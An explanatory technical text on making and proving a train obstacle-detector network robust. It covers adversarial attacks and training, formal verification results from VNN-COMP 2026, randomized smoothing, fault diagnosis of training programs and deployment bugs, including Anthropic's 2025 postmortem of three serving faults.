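AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest change that alters the answer, and an attack that changes random squares without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and one attack makes it misclassify 300 of those while another makes it misclassify 310. Robust accuracy is 50% under the first attack alone and 49% under the second. If the two attacks together cover 360 distinct images, robust accuracy against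 both is 44%.

Because AutoAttack has no settings to tune, developers cannot weaken it by accident. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), its creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended networks and found that most earlier results had overstated robustness by over ten percentage points. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks networks using AutoAttack but also invites attacks tailored to particular defences, because developers may otherwise adapt their defences to AutoAttack.

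### The best robust accuracy so far

Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the leading networks on the RobustBench leaderboard reach 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, and 62.12% on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. Bunzel also notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

Published ImageNet results go higher. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained very large networks on web images and reached 71.0% accuracy under attack and 83.9% on clean images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under attack with the help of artificial training images. Even then, the network misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images, either unaltered or after a barely visible change.

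Some of the progress in robustness may be a form of data leakage. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) finds that robustness improves most on test images that closely resemble some of the artificial training images. Training on only the 1% or so of artificial images most similar to the test images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

### What raises robustness, and what it costs

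Adversarial training works best against adversarial examples. At each training step, the program attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage:

choose the weights that minimise the average over training images of (the highest loss within ε)

Adversarial training with three PGD steps per image takes about four times the usual computing for each weight update, and it lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that clean accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the perturbation limit. On ImageNet, where every comparison used the same design, the average loss was 8.5 points. If the train's network lost that much accuracy on ordinary frames, protecting it against a rare attacker would make it more dangerous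 in everyday operation.

A much smaller ε can avoid this loss. *RobustART* (2021) reports that training with ε = 0.5/255 made transformers, a common network design that processes an image in patches, more accurate on clean images and more robust to natural disturbances. The same training made convolutional networks, an older design, less accurate on clean images.

Augmentation, or training on altered images, takes fewer resources. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) applied the style of other pictures to artificial images. The restyled images were less realistic by a standard measure, but training on them still made classifiers more robust to common corruptions.

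Engineers can also add small correction layers to an existing detector and train only those layers on corrupted data. Thai and colleagues did this with a detector that scored 85.9 for finding cars in clear conditions but 34.6 in simulated snow. The added layers raised the snow score to 54.7 without lowering the clear-weather score, and increased processing time from 43.5 to 47 milliseconds per frame. This kind of repair has limits, since a separately designed detector scored 85.3 in the same snow.

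Larger networks are usually more robust without being less accurate on clean images. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 networks on images with altered colours, geometric patterns, pasted objects or common corruptions, and on artistic versions of the images. They measured the share of correctly classified images that were misclassified after the change. On average, this share was 13.4 percentage points lower for networks ten times larger and 3.2 points lower for networks trained on ten times more data. Because larger networks are usually trained on more data, they also fitted both effects together, which reduced the differences to 12.5 points for size and 0.5 for data. Careful selection of data may matter more than quantity. The largest DINOv2 network, trained on 142 million selected images, had the best result, narrowly ahead of networks trained on about 155 times as many images.

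Larger networks take longer to run. At ten frames a second, the train's network has 100 milliseconds per frame. Thai and colleagues measured about 255 milliseconds for MoME, which performed best with missing sensors, so the train would need faster hardware to run it.

### Gains that carry over and gains that do not

Robustness to one disturbance only partly carries over to others. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on images covered with geometric patterns, which made the networks more robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and angles but not new colours. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not protect a network against other kinds.

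A defence can also help with problems it was not designed for. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested an adversarial defence that attackers had already defeated and found that it made networks much steadier under ordinary small changes such as noise and slight movement. However, Zimmerli and colleagues did not run gradient-based attacks on the large networks in their study, so those networks' good results do not show that they would withstand PGD.

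Combining attacks exposes weaknesses that single attacks miss. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 defended networks with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

A network that is robust to bad images may also not be robust to bad training data. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) adapts pretrained networks to chest X-rays with deliberately wrong labels. DINOv3 scored highest with clean labels, at 90.3 on a scale where guessing gives 50. With 40% noise in the labels, it fell to 77.9, below the 80.7 of a network pretrained on ImageNet labels. A hospital that chose DINOv3 for its ImageNet-C score would still need to check the labels in its own training data.

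### Are small perturbations relevant to accidents?

Critics object that adversarial tests allowing only small changes have little to do with real accidents. Fog changes an image far more than ε allows. In the light fog from the metamorphic test, a dark jacket 760 metres away changes from shade 40 to about 125 if the fog has shade 200. That is a change of about 85 shades, while the attacker is limited to four. Even a saboteur would be more likely to put up a printed pattern, which changes a small part of the image a lot, than to alter every pixel slightly. Someone who can alter every pixel already has access to the camera's data and could replace the whole picture.

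Defenders of limiting perturbations to a fixed size ε reply that a precise limit makes results comparable and allows mathematical proof, which nobody can offer for "all realistic fog". Even without an attacker, JPEG compression and 8-bit conversion introduce small changes that can alter a network's decisions. But the worst case within ε greatly overstates the effect of these changes, because they are not aimed at the network's weaknesses.

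The objection is right about priorities. For the train, tests with fog, unfamiliar lines and failed sensors should come first, because these things will happen. Adversarial tests become important if outsiders can reach the camera's data, and they can help engineers compare two versions of a network. However, engineers cannot use robust accuracy to calculate the failure rate, because nobody knows how often an attack will occur.

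## Proving that no small change of input causes a failure

When an attack finds no failure, the attack may simply have been too weak. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody thought to try. Engineers search for such proofs with programs called verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, state the problem as follows:

f(x) ≥ 0 for every input x in the set D

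For a classifier, f is the score of the correct class minus the score of each other class, so a negative value means that another class scored higher. The input set D might contain every picture that differs from a given camera frame by at most ε per pixel. The verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and an unsound verifier can give engineers a false proof. It is complete if it reports every true property as true, so an incomplete verifier can leave some true properties unproven.

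### A bound worked out by hand

Take a small network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose any y above 2.5 would be dangerous. At the four corners of the input square, y is 2, 2, 0 and 0. These values are all below 2.5, but y could still be higher than 2.5 elsewhere in the square.

The quickest proof method uses intervals. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it assumes both ReLUs can output 2 at once. The first reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and the second only when x₂ = −1.

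Linear bound propagation keeps the link. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU curve lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel and the bound drops from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5. The verifier now splits the problem according to the sign inside each ReLU:

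1. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU is zero. The line for the second gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2.
2. If x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both zero or more, y is exactly 2x₁, which is at most 2.
3. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more and x₁ − x₂ is negative, y is exactly x₁ + x₂, which is again at most 2.

These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. This method, called branch-and-bound, saves work by splitting a case only until its bound proves the property, which is why the first case needed no second split.

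The number of cases can double with every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier needs bounds tight enough to settle most branches before they split into more cases.

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* describes the leading family of verifiers. CROWN passes straight-line bounds through the network layer by layer. α-CROWN also tunes the lines. For example, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU curve, so α-CROWN can search for the α that gives the tightest final bound. β-CROWN adds the conditions from the splits, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, to the calculation. For networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs or similar functions, β-CROWN is complete, though it may need a lot of time and memory.

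### Collision avoidance, where proof fits the need

Proof works best when a network is small, has few inputs and does a job that engineers can describe in numbers. The neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, meets all these conditions. It has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and outputs a score for each of five possible turn advisories.

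One of the ten standard properties requires the network to advise "Clear-of-Conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away. Here the set D is a region of possible encounters rather than the surroundings of one recorded example. Engineers need no labelled test set for this property because the rule specifies the correct advice for every encounter in the region.

Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that early verifiers took between seconds and days per question and never finished some. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific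 encounter in which a network breaks the written rule, so engineers know what to investigate or repair.

### A controller in a closed loop

These proofs cover one decision at a time, but an aircraft that follows an advisory changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. Closed-loop verification covers the whole sequence:

1. Start with a set of possible positions and speeds.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in that set.
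3. Use the equations of motion to bound where the vehicle can be after one control step.
4. Check whether this new set touches a forbidden region, then repeat from step 2.

Each round starts from an overestimate, so the set can grow until it includes dangerous states that the vehicle would never reach. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this problem in a spacecraft-docking task. Simulations looked stable, but the computed set grew rapidly and no tool completed a proof for the full range of starting states. The controllers in their 12 benchmarks have at most about a thousand neurons.

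One of these benchmarks, VerticalCAS, concerns a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The intruder is about 130 feet below, the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on every verdict:

| Descent rate at the start (feet per second) | Pilot responds moderately | Pilot responds in the worst permitted way |
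|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, whether the network is at fault depends on what the engineers assume about the pilot. At 28.5 feet per second, the network isn't the cause of the failure, because no advice could satisfy the specification. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Even if the pilot applied it at once, the aircraft would sink another 28.5²/(2 × 10.7), or 38 feet, and it has at most 33 feet to spare. The specification is also stricter than safety requires, because the aircraft are still 15 seconds apart horizontally when the check ends.

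### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, giving up earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs 150. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost and scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions:

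| Tool | Score | Questions solved | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
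| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 92%. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

Penalties can cancel all the points a tool earns. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 questions, but 86 penalised answers brought its total to −3,270 points, so it scored zero.

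The results on image networks are mixed. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of a simplified object detector, each requiring that the detector still find an object when the image changes slightly. This task is the closest to the train's, but the detector's images measure 52 by 52 pixels, and a two-million-pixel frame is about 740 times larger. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

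### How far to trust a verifier

The penalty counts are a poor measure of soundness. They mix wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, and Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples it had found. They also miss many "true" answers that were never proven. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false "true" is penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox reports some properties as true after sampling the network's outputs and searching for extremes, a method its developer calls unsound. It gave 204 such answers without a penalty.

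The organisers therefore cannot always tell whether an unusual result is correct. On a benchmark of 200 questions about vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 and α,β-CROWN for 123. ACT may be much better at this kind of network, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which a strong attack succeeded, so counterexamples that would expose a false proof would be hard to find.

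One way to test verifiers is to give them problems with known answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains problems with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. It exposed a bug, since fixed, in auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, instead built networks that are certain to be robust. In one design, the first layers map every input in the set being checked to the same point, so the output cannot change however complicated the later layers are. These tests revealed another bug and several problems with numerical tolerance.

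Tolerance causes trouble when a result lies close to the limit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limit by a tiny amount. In the hand-worked example, y never exceeds 2, so a verifier can prove "y is at most 2". Under the earlier rule, however, the input (1, 1), where y is exactly 2, would count as a violation, so both the proof and the counterexample would count as correct. In 2025, the organisers scored the results under two different rules, and two tools swapped places (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

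For 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the stated set. If its output missed the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. In the longer term, they want to require verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check each step.

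### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

An attack gives an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower one. Ladner and colleagues report both for four networks that classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. All figures except ε are percentages of the test images, and adding the unresolved images to the proved ones gives the upper end of the range:

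| Network | ε | Correct on clean images | Proved robust | Unresolved | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49 to 36.83 |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60 to 35.92 |

In the first row, the network misclassifies 16.46% of the clean images, and another 10.92% have a known counterexample. A further 6.58%, or 658 images, have neither a known counterexample nor a proof that none exists. If a better attack found counterexamples for 200 of them and a longer search proved 300 others robust, the range would shrink to between 69.04% and 70.62%. The search had already used 7.6 days of computing on the unresolved images alone.

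At ε = 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may still be more robust. The verifier left more than twice as many images unresolved for the wide network as for the standard one, so the range of possible values for its true robust accuracy extends both lower and higher. Ranking the two by certified accuracy alone would partly measure how easy they are to verify.

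All these networks went through certified training, which makes proofs easier. Ordinary adversarial training reduces the loss under attack. The method used here, MTL-IBP, adds the worst loss that the interval method cannot rule out:

training loss = (1 − k) × loss under attack + k × loss from interval bounds

A larger k, between 0 and 1, favours weights for which even crude bounds are fairly tight, but it makes the network much less accurate. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57% for the certified networks at ε = 8/255.

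Training with sets of inputs can also speed up closed-loop proofs. In a robot-navigation task described by Sasaki and colleagues, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained this way.

### Randomized smoothing

Networks too large for branch-and-bound can still get a guarantee of a different kind. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's single answer with a vote:

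1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.
2. Run the network on each copy and take the most common answer.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit p for the share of noisy copies that get this answer.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the radius within which the vote cannot change.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard radius in 2019:

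radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The radius limits the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so their votes cannot differ much. In the worst case, the boundary between two answers is a flat surface, which lies σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the image if a share p of the noisy copies falls on the near side.

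Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the network detects a person in all of 1,000 noisy copies. By the 3/n rule, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.75, or 0.69. If the network detected a person in all of 100,000 copies, the radius would still be only 1.00.

The method treats the network as a black box, so its size and design don't matter. However, the guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, so the train would have to run the vote on every frame. With 1,000 copies per frame, this means 10,000 network runs a second.

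A radius of 0.69 is also small for a large picture. It allows a change of about an eighth of one shade per pixel when spread over two million pixels, and it is too small to turn a single pixel from black to white. But a much larger radius would make no sense for distant people. If a person covers 50 pixels and differs from the background by a tenth of the brightness scale, erasing that person is a change of √50 × 0.1, or about 0.71. A larger radius would include pictures with nobody in them, for which "person" is the wrong answer.

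### What a proof leaves out

Robustness proofs usually assume that the original image is labelled correctly. If the labellers and the network both mistake the grey tarpaulin for clear track, a verifier may prove that the network will still overlook it after any small change to the image. The ACAS Xu proofs avoid this problem because they check the network against written rules, which image recognition lacks.

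The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the set either. A proof for ε = 2/255 doesn't apply to fog, which changes pixels far more than that. Engineers can partly get around this by adding layers to the front of the network that compute the disturbance. If those layers used the fog formula from the metamorphic test, the verifier would only have to cover a range of values for one input, the fog's density, instead of two million separate pixel changes.

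Several benchmarks in the competition work this way. Six tools solved all 72 questions about digits that a generative model had slanted. Three tools solved 99 of 100 questions about an indoor camera that moves slightly, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof covers only the images that the formula or generative model can produce, and real fog is patchier than the fog the formula produces. Proofs for all 30,000 recorded encounters would also not cover new encounters.

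The third gap is that most verifiers model a network that calculates with exact numbers, while the deployed one rounds after every operation. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format cannot hold 2²⁴ + 1, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Chips that add many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

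*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the proofs of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculation and behave differently on particular hardware. Every verifier they tested missed this. Such a network needs a malicious designer, but ordinary rounding can also invalidate a proof when the margin is very small. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

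Engineers can instead verify the program that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 examples written in C. Most verdicts were inconclusive and about 3% were wrong, so these tools are not yet a practical alternative.

For the train, the conversion to 8-bit numbers matters more than the order of additions. Rane found that such conversions can change decisions even when accuracy holds, so a proof about the original 32-bit network does not carry over, and the team would have to verify the converted network. One advantage of converted networks is that they add whole numbers, which gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which limits the rounding error, as a possible route to proofs that hold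 for the deployed network.

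## Finding the cause when a network fails

When the train's network fails to detect a person, the fault may be in the training pictures, the training code, the conversion of the network to run on the train's chip, or the software that feeds in the camera frames. Retraining, the usual first response, helps only when the fault is in the pictures or the training setup. Engineers therefore look for the cause before changing anything, starting with the quickest checks to save time.

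### A diagnostic order

1. Reproduce the failure. Store the frame, the weights and the software versions, and run the network on that frame again. If it fails on only one machine, a defective chip may be the cause, even if the symptoms look like a software bug.
2. Fix the random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Then retrain with a few other seeds to see whether the failure was bad luck.
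3. Look at the data exactly as it enters the network, after all scaling and cropping, with the labels drawn on top.
4. Check the loss before training, then train on one small batch until the network has memorised it.
5. Train in full while recording the loss, gradients and activations.
6. Compare the deployed network with the original, layer by layer.

This order suits a network that has never worked. If the network detects a person in a stored frame in the laboratory but misses that person in the same frame on the train, engineers should go straight to step 6, because the difference must have arisen after training.

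The first half of step 4 relies on calculating the loss an untrained network should have. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. An untrained network should spread its probability evenly over its C classes, so its first loss should be close to ln C. With three classes (person, signal post and clear track), that is ln 3, or about 1.10. A first loss of 8 would mean that the network gives the correct class a probability of only about 0.03%, so the starting weights, the scaling or the loss function is probably wrong.

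A network with millions of weights should easily memorise 16 frames. If it doesn't, the likely cause is the code or the settings, and collecting more frames would waste money.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) packages 18 such checks into a tool that typically runs in one second. One check replaces the first image in a batch with a copy of the second and confirms that the predictions for all the other images stay the same. This exposed a real bug in a published image classifier, whose predictions depended on which other images were in the batch. On 191 networks of kinds not used in its development, the tool detected 78% of planted bugs, compared with 48% for a program that monitors training. But among real bugs, only 3 of 28 reproduced from a programming forum, and 3 of 18 silent training errors from another collection, were of a kind that checks before training could detect. A network that passes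 these checks may therefore still have bugs, which is a reason to go on to step 5.

### Common faults and their symptoms

The taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues can help narrow the search for a cause. It sorts 375 faults into 92 types under five headings: model structure, input shape and format, training (including the training data), use of graphics chips, and calls to the programming library. Missing preprocessing, such as forgetting to scale the inputs, was the most frequent type, with 33 cases. One developer had loaded images with the colour axis in the wrong place, and the program ran anyway. All 14 reports of too little training data and 12 of the 13 reports of wrong labels came from interviews. The taxonomy dates from 2019, before large pretrained networks became common, but later diagnostic tools use its categories.

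Engineers normally see a symptom first and have to work back to the fault. *TFCheck* (2019), for example, links a strongly fluctuating loss to an unsuitable learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) or a very small batch. These are common symptoms and their usual causes:

| Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| First loss far from ln C | wrong loss function, unscaled inputs, bad starting weights |
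| Network cannot memorise one batch | disconnected layer, weights that the training program never updates, wrong loss function |
| Loss jumps up and down | learning rate too high, batch too small |
| Loss falls very slowly | learning rate too low, vanishing gradients |
| Loss becomes infinite or undefined | exploding gradients, learning rate too high, division by zero |
| Many ReLUs output zero for every image | learning rate too high, bad starting weights |
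| Good results on training data, poor on new data | too little or too uniform data, too many training rounds |
| Good results in the laboratory, poor on the train | different preprocessing, faulty conversion, new conditions |

A gradient measures how much the loss changes when a weight changes. The training program calculates it from the last layer back to the first, multiplying by the slope of each layer's activation function. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, has a slope of at most 0.25. Ten sigmoid layers can therefore shrink the gradient to about a millionth of its size (0.25¹⁰), so the first layers hardly learn. *DeepDiagnosis* (2021) found that this problem was common in a collection of programs with many sigmoid and similar layers.

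The same symptom can have several causes, and a warning can point to the wrong one. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes a check that compares the gradient from the data with the gradient from regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. The check repeatedly warned that the penalty was too strong when the real problem was that the data gradient had vanished to zero, which made even a normal penalty look too large by comparison. An engineer who trusted the warning would have wasted time adjusting the penalty.

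### Tools that diagnose a training run

AutoTrainer automates part of this table with fixed rules. According to *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023), it records a training run and checks for vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, ReLUs stuck at zero, an oscillating loss and slow progress. If it finds one of these problems, it tries built-in remedies one at a time, continuing the training from the existing weights, until the problem disappears or it runs out of remedies. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) says AutoTrainer reportedly found 316 problems in 262 programs and fixed 309 of them.

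Fixed rules miss a fault that produces none of the listed symptoms. *DeepFD* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tiny network trained to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% because the learning rate and loss function were unsuitable and the training was too short, yet AutoTrainer found no problem in any of ten runs.

DeepFD learns the link between symptoms and faults from examples instead:

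1. Plant known faults in hundreds of working programs and train them all.
2. Record 20 signals during each run, such as the loss and the number of times it rose.
3. Summarise each signal with eight statistics, such as its variance, which gives 160 numbers per run.
4. Train classifiers to predict the fault type from these numbers.
5. For a new program, predict the fault types and find the lines of code that set the corresponding options.

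In the example, DeepFD reported all three faults and also flagged the activation functions as a possible fault. With all four changed, the network reached 100% accuracy. On a benchmark of real faulty programs, DeepFD correctly diagnosed 52%, compared with 27% for the best earlier tool.

Structural mistakes are hard to recognise from training signals alone, so *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) adds features of the code, such as layer types. Its tool, DEFault, first classifies a program as faulty or not, then predicts the category of fault, and finally estimates which structural features contributed most to that prediction. On 52 real faulty programs, it recognised about 94% as faulty and found the root cause in about 63%. The 94% is less impressive than it sounds because every program in the benchmark was faulty, so a tool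 that labelled every program faulty would have scored 100%.

### Why diagnosers do badly on new programs

A learned diagnoser is useful to most teams only if it works on programs outside its training data. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) tested this with DynFault, a collection of 5,542 training runs from 38 real programs with planted faults. In one test, runs of the same program could appear in both the diagnoser's training data and its test data. In the other, all runs of a program were in one set or the other, so every test program was new to the diagnoser.

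The classifier chose among four fault types after five epochs, or passes through the training data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the four types, was 0.469 on familiar programs and 0.279 on new ones. Random guessing would score 0.25, which is within the margin of error for the new programs (0.232 to 0.319). Using DeepFD's and DEFault's features with the type of classifier their developers had used gave a balanced accuracy of over 0.65 on familiar programs, but 0.32 on new ones.

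The classifiers had largely learned to recognise programs instead of faults. Suppose most planted faults in program A concern its layers and most of those in program B concern its loss function. A classifier that recognises A from its typical loss values can answer "layer" every time and will usually be right, but this is no help with program C. Jahan confirmed the explanation in several ways:

- From the same signals, a classifier could name the program in 62% of runs, when guessing among 38 programs would give 2.6%.
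- After random shuffling of the fault labels within each program, accuracy on a six-type version of the task fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. Guessing would give 0.17.
- Rescaling the signals separately for each program made the programs hard to recognise. Accuracy on familiar programs fell from 0.468 to 0.325, while accuracy on new ones hardly changed.

Some signals did carry over to new programs. Curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, helped identify runs whose loss exploded. Given one exploding and one stable run from new programs, a classifier ranked the exploding run as riskier 97.7% of the time with curvature and 91.8% without it, although the margins of error overlap. The classifier needed data from only the first epoch, when 96% of the explosions happened.

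Loss and accuracy alone also worked on new programs when the task was to detect a large gap between training and validation results, with a ranking score of 0.858. Adding detailed records of activations, gradients and memory use raised the score on familiar programs from 0.874 to 0.897 but lowered it on new ones to 0.612.

The gap was measured on planted faults and small forum programs, so its size for real faults in large networks is somewhat uncertain. Still, the train's team should not expect much from a diagnoser trained on other people's programs. Training one on the team's own past runs could work better, because each new run of the obstacle detector would then come from a program already in the training data.

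### Faults added on the way to the train

A well-trained network can still fail once it is on the train. The simplest cause is a difference in preprocessing, since the onboard software often uses different code to prepare images than was used in training. If one program stores colours as red, green, blue and the other as blue, green, red, an orange vest with the values (255, 140, 0) turns bright blue. If the network learned from pixel values between 0 and 1 but receives values between 0 and 255, its inputs are 255 times too large.

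Converters can also store an array of weights with its axes in the wrong order. Conversion to 8-bit numbers can lose too much precision if the range is badly chosen. Suppose a neuron's outputs normally lie between 0 and 10. Dividing this range into 255 steps makes each step about 0.04, which is small enough. But if lens flare in one of the frames used to set the range drives the neuron's output to 500, each step grows to almost 2, and an ordinary output of 0.9 rounds to zero.

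To find such faults, engineers run the same frame through the original and deployed networks, save the output of every layer and calculate

relative difference = size of (deployed output − original output) / size of original output

where the size is the square root of the summed squares. They compare the prepared input first. If that matches and the layers then differ by 0.4%, 0.7%, 0.9%, 35% and 41%, the fault is in the fourth layer or its conversion. Small differences are normal after rounding, so the sudden jump is what matters. Engineers can then undo one change at a time. If the jump disappears with 32-bit numbers, the 8-bit conversion caused it. If it disappears when they switch off the compiler's optimisations, they have probably found a compiler bug.

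A compiler rewrites a network into faster code for a particular chip, and its bugs can change the network's outputs without any error message. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these bugs in PyTorch, a major neural network library. Of 296 high-priority bug reports in one year, 57 concerned wrong outputs from compiled networks. One such bug prevented a language model from training properly. Among 116 confirmed cases, the most common kind involved operations that overwrite data in place, where the compiler lost track of other parts of the program that still used the same data. Five existing testing tools together found only about a third of the bugs in a benchmark. Even a popular compiler may produce wrong outputs, so a team should repeat the layer comparison after every compiler update.

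### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model. Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, which makes it harder to give every user the same quality.

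| Fault | Start | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | corrected routing from 4 September |
| Wrong settings on servers with Google's chips | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in program code | return to the old settings on 2 September |
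| Compiler bug on Google's chips | 25 to 26 August | the most probable next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | return to older code from 4 September, then a more exact calculation |

The first fault was small until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers made it much worse. Routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message misrouted.

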